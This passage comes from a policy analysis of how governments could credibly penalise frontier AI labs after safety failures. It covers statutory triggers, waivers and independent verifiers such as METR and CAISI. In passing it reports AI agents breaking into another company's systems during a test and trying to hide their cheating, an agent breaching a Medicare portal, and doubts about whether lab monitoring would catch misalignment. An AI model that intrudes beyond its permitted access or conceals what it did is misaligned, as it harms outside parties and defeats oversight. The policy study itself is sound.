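Australia has no frontier lab of its own and no lead over China to protect, so L, the value officials put on the lab's part in the national lead, would be close to zero in the model. Yet the government chose to write rules for all labs instead of cutting off the one that had broken into its system. This suggests that a government may prefer general rules even when it is not competing with China for the lead in AI. However, Australia had other reasons to be cautious, because it depends on American technology and on its alliance with the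 United States.

### Subpoenas and a task force

The strongest official response in Washington came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Walker (2026) reported on September 30 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents about recent safety incidents (*Scoop*). CBS News (2026) linked the subpoenas to growing public concern about frontier models (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency, according to Stanciuc (2026) (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

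Between those two reports, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI. He put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC in charge, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The FTC chairman, whose agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, would therefore help lead a group that sought the industry's views. That could help him better understand the labs' safety problems, but it could also make him more reluctant to penalize the labs.

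An investigation harms the government much less than withdrawing support does. If the Pentagon drops a lab, it loses the use of that lab's models, but it can keep using them if the FTC demands documents or a court imposes a fine. K is close to zero in those cases, so officials have less reason to back down.

A smaller penalty can therefore deter a lab better than a larger one that officials are unlikely to impose. In the model, care costs a lab 2, and investigators have a 50 percent chance of proving carelessness. Suppose the government would fine a lab in 80 percent of proven cases. A fine of 5, half of what the lab would lose if the government withdrew its support, would then be just enough to make care worthwhile:

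0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.

But a fine can be harder to impose than the model suggests. A government customer can often stop buying from a lab without proving that the lab broke the law, although the Anthropic rulings show that courts may limit how it does so. The FTC has to prove a violation. For a first violation of the law against unfair or deceptive practices, it usually obtains an order to change the company's conduct and can seek fines if the company later breaks the order. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified at the September hearing, said that existing laws, including those against unfair or deceptive practices, might offer ways to hold labs accountable. But he told Tech Policy Press that he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer clearer legislation, as Liu reported.

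A lab with Anthropic's revenue might also treat a fine as a business expense. And a fine would leave agencies using the lab's models, even if those models were unsafe for government work. Withdrawing support would punish the lab and end the agencies' exposure to its models.

### Why the labs kept their support

The table compares the main failures. For contrast, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products three days after Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum.

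| Failure | Support at stake | Official response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok praised Hitler, July 2025 | New Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million | The Pentagon went ahead | Days |
| Grok made sexualized images, around the start of 2026 | A place on Pentagon networks | Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would adopt Grok | Days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, disclosed July 2026 | OpenAI's federal contracts | A Senate investigation and FTC subpoenas | About two and three months after disclosure |
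| OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Australian data center approvals | Australia announced plans for a regulator and penalties | Two months after OpenAI's notice |

Perhaps US officials were unwilling to give up a leading lab. This explanation fits OpenAI better than xAI, which was easy to replace in July 2025. Warren's office later cited an NBC News report that xAI had been a late addition to the Pentagon's group of suppliers. By the time OpenAI's failures became public, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic and so had one fewer alternative. Each lab the government cuts off makes the next one harder to replace, so carrying out one threat can make the others less credible.

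Officials may also have thought the failures were too small to justify withdrawing support. None of the incidents is known to have killed anyone, and none happened on a US military system. The Pentagon may therefore have judged that B, the further harm that a withdrawal would avert, was close to zero. This explanation is more plausible for Grok's offensive posts than for the hundreds of agents that attacked another company and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI's models did this during a test, so Pentagon officials had good reason to ask what they might do on a government network.

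A simpler explanation is that no official had to decide whether to withdraw support. A contract continues unless an official stops it, and none of these failures seems to have triggered a rule requiring an agency to reconsider. Anthropic's refusal was different because Hegseth had set a deadline, which forced him either to act or to back down in public. Officials also could not respond to incidents they did not know about, and when OpenAI's agents were misbehaving in May and June, the company itself had not yet discovered many of the cases.

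Or officials may have expected other penalties to be enough. OpenAI faced a lawsuit and the FTC investigation, and Hawley and Murphy want to make companies like it liable for hacking by their AI agents. Several US states had started to act against xAI by late January, according to a Wired headline that Warren's office cited. But about two weeks before that article appeared, Hegseth had announced that the Pentagon would adopt Grok, so the states' actions are a poor explanation for his decision.

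These explanations can all be partly true, and four failures at two labs are too few to tell them apart. An official who would never drop OpenAI and one who would drop it only after a much worse accident would both have kept its contracts in 2026. A serious failure on a government system by an easily replaced lab would be a better test. It would also help to require agencies to decide within a month of a serious incident whether to keep the lab's contract, and to publish their reasons. Those reasons could show whether an agency kept a contract because it considered the failure too small or the lab too valuable.

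## Do triggers written into law hold when national security is invoked?

Congress could force agencies to make that decision with a statutory trigger, a provision that ends or suspends support when a defined event occurs unless someone intervenes. It has written triggers covering aid to Pakistan, overpriced weapons and the Chinese-owned app TikTok. In all three cases, officials argued that national security required them to continue, and they mostly found a way. But in 1990 a trigger stopped aid to Pakistan that the administration reportedly wanted to continue for another six months.

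### How a trigger works

Suppose Congress wanted to suspend a lab's federal contracts after a serious safety incident. The law would have to settle five points:

1. The event that sets it off, such as a lab's failure to report within 72 hours that its agents had broken into someone else's computers.
2. Who certifies whether the event happened.
3. Which support stops automatically, for example new orders at once and existing contracts after 90 days.
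4. Who can grant a waiver, on what grounds and for how long.
5. What the lab must do to get its support back, such as passing an outside review of its repairs.

Without a trigger written into law, a contract continues if nobody acts. A trigger ends the contract unless an official signs a document that Congress, reporters and rival labs can read. That burden is the override cost, A in the model, and if it is high enough, officials will let the support end.

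The size of A depends on how easily officials can get around the rule, and they can do so at each of the five points. They can interpret the triggering event narrowly, certify that it hasn't happened, cut off very little support, grant a waiver, or restore support the next day.

| | Pressler Amendment (1985) | Nunn–McCurdy law (since 2009) | TikTok law (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A year without a certificate that Pakistan has no nuclear device | Unit cost rises 25 percent over the current estimate or 50 percent over the original | January 19, 2025 passes without a qualifying sale |
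| Who certifies | The president | The defense secretary, who can delegate | The president |
| What stops | Most US aid to Pakistan | The weapons program | App stores and hosting companies' support for TikTok |
| Way out | None at first | Certify that the program meets five conditions | One extension of up to 90 days |
| How support returns | A new certificate or a new law | A restructured program and a fresh approval | A sale |

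### Aid to Pakistan

The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred US aid to countries outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter applied it to Pakistan in 1979, after the discovery of Pakistan's enrichment plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). That December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States came to rely on Pakistan to pass aid to the rebels fighting them. Withholding aid from Pakistan would now have done more harm to US interests, so the Reagan administration worked with Congress to waive the amendment for five years. Pakistan had not given up enrichment, and it secretly worked on a nuclear bomb during the 1980s.

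In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that US aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Without the certificate, most economic and military aid would stop (Arms Control Association). Larry Pressler, one of the amendment's Senate sponsors, later wrote that the Reagan administration had asked for the law, so he was astounded when Reagan never enforced it, and that only George H. W. Bush did. A Pakistani nuclear historian wrote in Dawn (*The correct narrative on Pressler*, 2017) that Pakistan had a clear understanding that the certificates would keep coming for as long as the aid package lasted. If so, Pakistan had little reason to fear the threat.

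The White House did keep issuing the certificates. Reagan signed one in October 1986 even though intelligence reports that officials considered reliable described dramatic progress toward a weapon, according to a newspaper article of the time, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*. His statement may still have been literally true. The wording gave him a lot of leeway, because a country can come very close to having a bomb before it "possesses" one.

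A harder case arose in July 1987, when US authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy beryllium and a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. Another 1985 law, the Solarz Amendment, required aid to stop if a government or its agents illegally sought American materials for a nuclear weapon. Only the president could act on a violation, and declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that his administration was divided. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to cut off aid and worried that State Department lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the amendment. The State Department warned Congress that a hasty reaction would weaken the president in talks with the Soviets about Afghanistan. Yet its own intelligence bureau concluded that the buying network could not exist without the Pakistani government's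 "approval, protection, and funding."

On December 17, 1987, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan signed another certificate, published as Reagan (1987), *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*. He told the Speaker of the House that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. He was defending the aid as a safety measure. An agency could defend its support for a careless lab in the same way, by saying that it can watch the lab more closely as a customer.

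Four weeks later Reagan accepted that the Solarz Amendment applied, and waived it. Reagan (1988) said in *White House Statement on the Continuation of Military Aid to Pakistan* that a cut-off would be "counterproductive for the strategic interests of the United States." Representative James Leach had predicted this the previous July, when he complained that the amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that "a national security waiver is virtually inevitable."

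Pakistan's Symington waiver was due to expire on September 30, 1987, and MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) reports that US aid stopped for six weeks that winter. Pakistan was then the third-largest recipient of US aid, with $480 million due for the year. Even during the Afghan war, the need to renew legal authority could hold up the money. But Congress soon approved a new waiver, this time for 30 months.

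Reagan certified Pakistan again in November 1988 (Heritage Foundation, *What Bush Should Tell Pakistan's Bhutto*). The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan the following February, but Bush still certified Pakistan that October (Bush 1989, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). Some US officials later said they had known at the time that Pakistan had probably crossed limits set by earlier administrations.

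In October 1990 Bush refused to certify. *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that about $500 million in aid was at stake and that the administration was asking Congress for permission to continue aid for six months. Members publicly showed little enthusiasm for the idea, and the aid stopped. Five years later, Pressler told the Senate that the United States still hadn't delivered 28 F-16 fighter jets that Pakistan had ordered (Congressional Record, 1995).

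By then Pakistan mattered less to Washington, and a growing crisis with India had made a Pakistani bomb look more dangerous. In the model, K had fallen and B had risen, so Bush might have cut some aid even without the law. But the reported request for six more months suggests the law made a difference. The Pressler Amendment had no waiver, so the administration needed Congress to create one, which it didn't do.

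The cut-off did not stop Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, and it didn't last. Congress exempted most economic aid in 1995 and later let the president waive the rest indefinitely by certifying that the restrictions were against US national security interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. George W. Bush used that power in September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan.

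### Weapons that cost too much

The Nunn–McCurdy law of 1982 deals with support closer to a lab's contracts. If the unit cost of a major weapon rises 15 percent above its current estimate or 30 percent above the original, the Pentagon must report a "significant" breach to Congress. At 25 or 50 percent the breach is "critical." Since 2009, the defense secretary has had to end a program after a critical breach unless he certifies that:

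- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military's needs;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the program matters more than others that would lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can keep costs under control.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 Nunn-McCurdy cost breaches in 47 programs between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) identifies only two programs that the Pentagon declined to recertify, a helicopter and a naval missile defense system. At least five others ended, but it was unclear whether the breaches were the reason. For most of those years, the law did not yet presume that a program would end.

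The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that only four of 37 programs with breaches since 2007 ended through the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* shows that 37 was the number of breaches, not programs, and that only 24 were critical. Four terminations for 24 critical breaches is about one in six. In the model, a lab took care only if it put the chance of withdrawal at 0.4 or more. At one in six, a careless lab would expect to lose

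1/6 × 0.5 × 10 ≈ 0.83,

less than half of the 2 it would spend on care. Its federal support would have to be worth 24, instead of 10, for the threat to work.

These counts may understate the law's effect, because managers may have controlled costs to avoid a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports that breaches averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. But the mix of programs also changed, so the decline doesn't prove that the threat of termination worked.

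The Pentagon could also once avoid a breach by raising the estimate against which Congress measured cost growth. Congress closed this loophole by adding the original estimate as a second benchmark, and 13 of the 17 breaches in the reports for 2005 were of that benchmark. An AI trigger would have the same weakness if it depended on whether a lab had followed its own safety policy, because the lab could loosen the policy first.

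The Sentinel missile program, which has no good substitute, survived a Pentagon review despite a large cost overrun. Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the land-based nuclear missile that the United States has operated for half a century. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the program had a critical cost breach. Tirpak (2024), in *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review as Costs Jump 81%*, reports that the Air Force first estimated the overrun at 37 percent, but a six-month review put it at 81 percent, with the total rising from roughly $78 billion to $140.9 billion.

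Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin delegated the decision to his acquisition chief, William LaPlante, who also had to approve the program's progress through development. In July, LaPlante certified that Sentinel met all five conditions. According to the Department of Defense, he cited the risks of not modernizing while competitors improved their nuclear forces. His team had examined four or five alternatives, including keeping Minuteman III until 2070, and found that each cost too much or failed to meet military requirements.

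Representative John Garamendi objected that the review had not covered whether the country needed as many land-based missiles as it had, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. LaPlante had instead looked for other ways to meet the existing requirements. If an agency were asked whether it could manage without a lab, it could likewise define its needs so that only that lab's model would meet them.

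The trigger still led LaPlante to withdraw Sentinel's approval to enter full development and order the Air Force to restructure the program, with smaller and simpler launch facilities. Work continued in the meantime. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the Air Force was still restructuring the program, the cost estimate was at least $141 billion, and the first flight had slipped about four years, to March 2028. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* set a target of the end of 2026 for a new approval. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were not ready.

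So the law forced the Pentagon to find out what had gone wrong and change the program, but did not end it. A similar rule for AI could let an agency keep an indispensable model while making the lab fix its testing. The lab could expect to keep its contract, but the cost and delay of those repairs would still give it an incentive to avoid the trigger.

### TikTok's missed deadline

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024 because members feared that Beijing could use TikTok to spy on Americans or influence what they saw. If the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, had not sold its US operations by January 19, 2025, companies that distributed or hosted the app would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the penalties could in theory total $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the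 law two days before the deadline.

The president could extend the deadline once, for up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making significant progress and that binding agreements were in place. Trump instead told the attorney general on January 20, his first day back in office, not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed the pause in April, June and September.

The threat did affect companies at first. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores in January and restored it in February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them they would not face penalties. She argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, although Congress had called the app itself a national security threat.

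In September 2025 Trump accepted a plan to move TikTok's American app into a joint venture in which ByteDance would own less than a fifth. The deal closed the following January, a year after the law's deadline. The law probably helped bring about the deal, since ByteDance had long resisted selling. But a lab's lawyers would also notice that the president avoided both the deadline and the conditions on extending it by telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law.

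Triggers are better suited to federal contracts than to a ban like the one on TikTok, because the ban works only if prosecutors enforce it. If Congress bars agencies from spending money on a lab's products after a defined event, the agencies have to break the law to keep paying. Officials who spend money without legal authority can face discipline or even prosecution, possibly under a later administration, so they would probably be more cautious than an attorney general who decides not to bring a case.

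### Triggers proposed for AI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a plan for federal regulation that would give a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The table lists the plan's two main triggers alongside proposals from Congress.

| Proposal | Event | Who certifies | What follows | Way out |
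|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's procurement gate | A frontier system has had no "recognized safety evaluation" | Not settled, though CAISI is the likeliest candidate | Agencies can't use it on their own systems or buy products that rely on it for sensitive work | No waiver mentioned |
| OpenAI's pre-release evaluation | A lab wants to release one of the most capable models | CAISI | The lab waits for the evaluation and publishes the findings | The lab can release the model if CAISI misses its deadline |
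| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | A developer deploys an advanced system without complying with a federal testing program | The Department of Energy | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Officials could decline to pursue the fines |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan's 2026 draft) | A safety incident | The lab reports it | The government receives a report | No waiver needed, because reporting doesn't end support |

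The procurement rule in OpenAI's plan comes closest to a trigger for withdrawing support. It would require agencies to exclude systems that had not been evaluated, but not systems that had failed an evaluation. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. A lab could therefore receive an alarming evaluation, publish it, explain why it disagreed and remain eligible for federal work.

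The gate would also have done little about the failures of 2026, because it depends on evaluations of systems as deployed, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A lab could lose control of an experimental model without affecting the status of the product it sells to the Pentagon. Like the gate, the plan's separate duty to report critical safety incidents applies to deployed models.

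Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She calls the gate one of the plan's more enforceable parts, because the government controls its own purchases and needs no new authority to restrict them. But there is no recognized evaluation for labs to pass, researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control, and too few auditors are qualified. She also points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which after four years still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

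If Congress passed the gate now and agencies applied it strictly, they would immediately need waivers to avoid dropping every frontier model. If Congress let agencies accept whatever tests the labs already run, every lab would pass. Congress could avoid both problems by first basing the gate on events that anyone can check, such as a late incident report or a refusal to let CAISI test a model, and adding test results once there are reliable tests.

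CAISI's capacity also matters. OpenAI's plan would let a lab release a model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, as Khan points out. She suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. A missed deadline would also complicate procurement, because a model that CAISI had been too busy to test could be sold to the public but remain barred from government systems through no fault of the lab. Officials would have good reason to make an exception, and exceptions could then become routine.

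Khan also warns that the gate could lead the government to buy from a short list of established companies. That would leave fewer substitutes, so the safety rule would raise K and make each approved lab harder to drop.

Anthropic published its own plan eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan, it proposes a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could stop companies from deploying models that fail, or reverse the deployment. That would fill the biggest gap in OpenAI's plan. But blocking a release takes a model away from every customer, so officials worried about China would have even more reason to allow the release than to keep a single contract.

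The White House took a more cautious approach in its June executive order, which made evaluation voluntary and put the NSA in charge of assessing risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Voluntary evaluation puts little pressure on labs if they can decline it without penalty.

### Making waivers harder to use

Requiring the government to publish its reasons is the easiest improvement, but it does little by itself. Reagan published his reasons for waiving the Solarz Amendment, and aid continued. Published reasons matter more if someone can challenge them, as Anthropic did when Hegseth failed to explain properly why milder measures would not work.

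An expiry date is stronger because it makes officials face the difficulty of an override at every renewal. In March 1990, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1990) waived the Symington Amendment only until April 1, 1991. Suppose that a lab's waiver needs renewal every six months and that each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success. The chance that support lapses is 20 percent at the first renewal, 36 percent by the second and 49 percent by the third, which is above the 40 percent needed to make the lab take care. This calculation is optimistic because it treats each renewal as independent, whereas an administration that badly needs a lab in January will probably still need it in July. A lab will also worry less about losing support in 18 months than about losing it now.

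POGO wants the Pentagon to get explicit approval from Congress before continuing a weapons program after a critical breach. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on what happens if Congress does not act. If a waiver takes effect unless Congress objects, the president can veto the objection, and opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If support ends unless Congress approves the waiver, either house can end it by doing nothing. The second rule worked against the administration in 1990. Congress could also require a vote within, say, 20 days, so that its leaders could not quietly let a waiver fail or spare members from taking a position.

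Requiring a vote in Congress would not guarantee that the trigger holds. Congress gave Pakistan the long Symington waivers of the 1980s. Members who represent districts with new data centers, or who fear China as much as the president does, might readily approve a waiver for a lab. They would at least have to do so in public, with the details of the incident in front of them.

Another weakness is that the official who certifies may have a stake in the result. LaPlante certified a program he was responsible for, and Reagan certified a partner he needed in a war. A law could instead let a body outside the agency that uses the lab decide whether the triggering event had happened, and leave the president to decide only whether to waive the consequences. The president could then no longer avoid the trigger by denying the facts, and would have to say openly that the lab's work was worth the risk.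 The outside body would need real authority, which Adelman's arms control agency lacked, and it is unclear whether any body is independent enough for the job.

Congress could also let competitors sue when an agency illegally keeps buying from a suspended lab. The TikTok law left enforcement to the attorney general, so Trump had to persuade only one subordinate. A competitor that lost sales would have a strong motive to go to court and a concrete loss to show a judge. It would also have a motive to exaggerate the lab's failings, so the law could limit these cases to simple questions, such as whether a waiver had expired, and leave judgments about safety to the certifier. Judges may still defer to the Pentagon in wartime, as the D.C. Circuit did in April, but that is harder to do when the question is whether a deadline has passed.

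### Why a law should still allow waivers

A trigger with no waiver would sometimes do serious harm. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals and only a suspended lab's model can find the flaw they are using. This is plausible, since the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity while the Pentagon's ban was still in force. If overriding the trigger were very difficult, officials would have to cut the lab off even when their estimate of K was honest and correct.

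Tests also produce false alarms. If CAISI tested five labs four times a year, and each test had a 5 percent chance of failing a safe model, it would wrongly fail one model a year on average. A rigid trigger would then cut off at least one careful lab in roughly two years out of three. Labs would learn that being careful did not protect them, and agencies would lose useful tools for no reason.

An extremely rigid law can even make a threat less believable, because a lab may expect Congress to repeal a law that would do great damage, much as Schelling's seller could pay to cancel the buyer's bet. Congress never repealed the Pressler Amendment outright, but it originally allowed no waiver and later allowed an indefinite one.

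False alarms and emergencies call for different remedies. A lab that disputes a test result could get a second test from different evaluators within two weeks, so that officials would not have to invoke national security to correct a mistake. In a real emergency, the president could keep using the lab's model for 30 days for named tasks, such as repairing hospital systems, but could not sign new contracts with the lab. After that, support would end unless Congress voted to continue it.

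## Can independent verifiers make the threat believable?

An independent verifier, separate from both the lab and the officials who support it, could decide whether the lab has set off a trigger by checking whether it met its safety duties. By late 2026, several organizations did some of this work, but no American one had both deep access to a lab and the power to penalize it.

### What better proof changes

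In the earlier model, an investigator had a 50 percent chance (d) of proving carelessness, and the lab took care only if p, the chance that the government would act on the proof, was at least 0.4. Suppose a good verifier raises d to 0.8. The lab now takes care if

p × 0.8 × 10 ≥ 2,

so p has to reach only 0.25. A threat that the lab considers rather doubtful could then be enough.

Better proof doesn't make the threat more believable if the lab knows that officials would ignore it. Officials would ignore it when substitutes are scarce and withdrawing support lowers their own payoff by 9.

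A verifier can influence officials by publishing what it finds. Officials can ignore a confidential memo without consequences, but ignoring a public report may lead to hostile hearings, bad press and other labs concluding that the rules won't be enforced. In the model, those consequences would have to add up to 9 to change the decision. A finding might also convince officials that the lab is more dangerous than they had thought, which would raise B, the harm they expect to prevent by acting.

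Officials may therefore prefer not to know whether a lab has failed. Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 5 when they keep supporting a lab after a proven failure. They would accept it, because withdrawing support would lose them 9. If the penalty were 12, they would withdraw support and lose the 9. They lose nothing if the verifier proves nothing, so up to a point, a stricter law gives them more reason to keep the verifier's budget small, narrow its questions or schedule its tests for after the contract is signed.

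The temptation is weaker when the danger threatens the officials themselves. A general has more reason to ask whether a model might sabotage his own network than whether the same lab's experimental agents might attack someone else's.

### Who could check the labs

The table compares the main candidates. Licensed private verifiers are still largely a proposal.

| Verifier | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can see | What follows from a bad finding |
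|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | What labs agree to share | Advice to labs and agencies |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | The lab invites it | Mainly donors | What the lab grants | A public report, with redactions |
| Licensed private verifiers | Government licenses them and the lab chooses one | The lab | What the license terms require | Loss of a certificate and its benefits |
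| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Documents and the model itself, on demand | Fines, or limits on selling the model in the EU |

CAISI has the closest ties to the agencies that would have to act, but it belongs to an administration that promotes American AI abroad. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, and the commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. An equally harsh report on OpenAI would embarrass the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

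Private verifiers could be more independent of the White House. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments set the safety results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the regulators' customers. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary version in which certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar arrangement but did not become law that year.

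Ball's version would tie a form of state support, legal protection, to a verdict on safety. A lab that lost its certificate would lose that protection, but the Pentagon could keep using its models, so officials would have little reason to intervene. The weakness is that each lab picks its own verifier. A strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one unless the government revoked the lenient one's license, and officials who wanted to protect a lab could choose not to.

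The EU AI Office is the only candidate in the table that already has strong legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The Commission has less of a stake than Washington in protecting a leading lab of its own. But European businesses depend on American models, and Trump has threatened tariffs over European rules for American technology companies. An EU finding would also have limited influence on US officials who see those rules as an attack on American industry.

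### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done the most visible outside work on the labs. It relies on donations and says it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. In early 2026 it persuaded four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to take part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study.

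METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator can criticize a lab that cooperates with it. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence from after the model's release suggested that the model could not do such work.

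The October review covered a different danger, that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

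This was a modest test of independence. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the company's argument but not investigate the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But the review agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, which gave the company less reason to block it. A harsher review would have better tested whether Anthropic would use its veto.

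The findings also show how hard it would be to attach a penalty to such a review. With no broken rule to point to, an official who wanted to keep Anthropic as a supplier could accurately quote the reviewers' view that the risk was low, and a critic could accurately quote their view of the evidence.

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings, but it can still require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

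METR published its first results from this access on November 5, and some were unwelcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote that threshold itself, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to it among recent changes to its safety policy. Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down, but METR found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also reported on November 5.

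Readers had to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could tell readers this and list in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that might speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants everyone to slow down, but outsiders cannot check the explanation. If the government were relying on the verifier, the evaluators could give the full evidence to a few cleared officials and congressional staff while competitors saw the redacted version.

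SE Gyges rejects the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the labs, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees, ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

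METR's published criticism suggests that these ties have not made it timid, so Gyges's point about authority seems more serious. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisor, and a supervisor who finds a problem can call on a regulator with legal powers, while METR's recourse is to publish a report. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

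Anthropic's other choices will also show how strictly it defines independence. It says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that helps clients adopt Claude.

A verifier's report matters little if the law makes it hard to act on, and a lab can sincerely welcome inspectors while lobbying against giving the government more power to use their findings. In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the draft seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems. The bill would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better but defended its wider record.

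### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a lab's employees. The company chooses what goes into its documents, but employees can tell evaluators which logs to ask for. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can do this.

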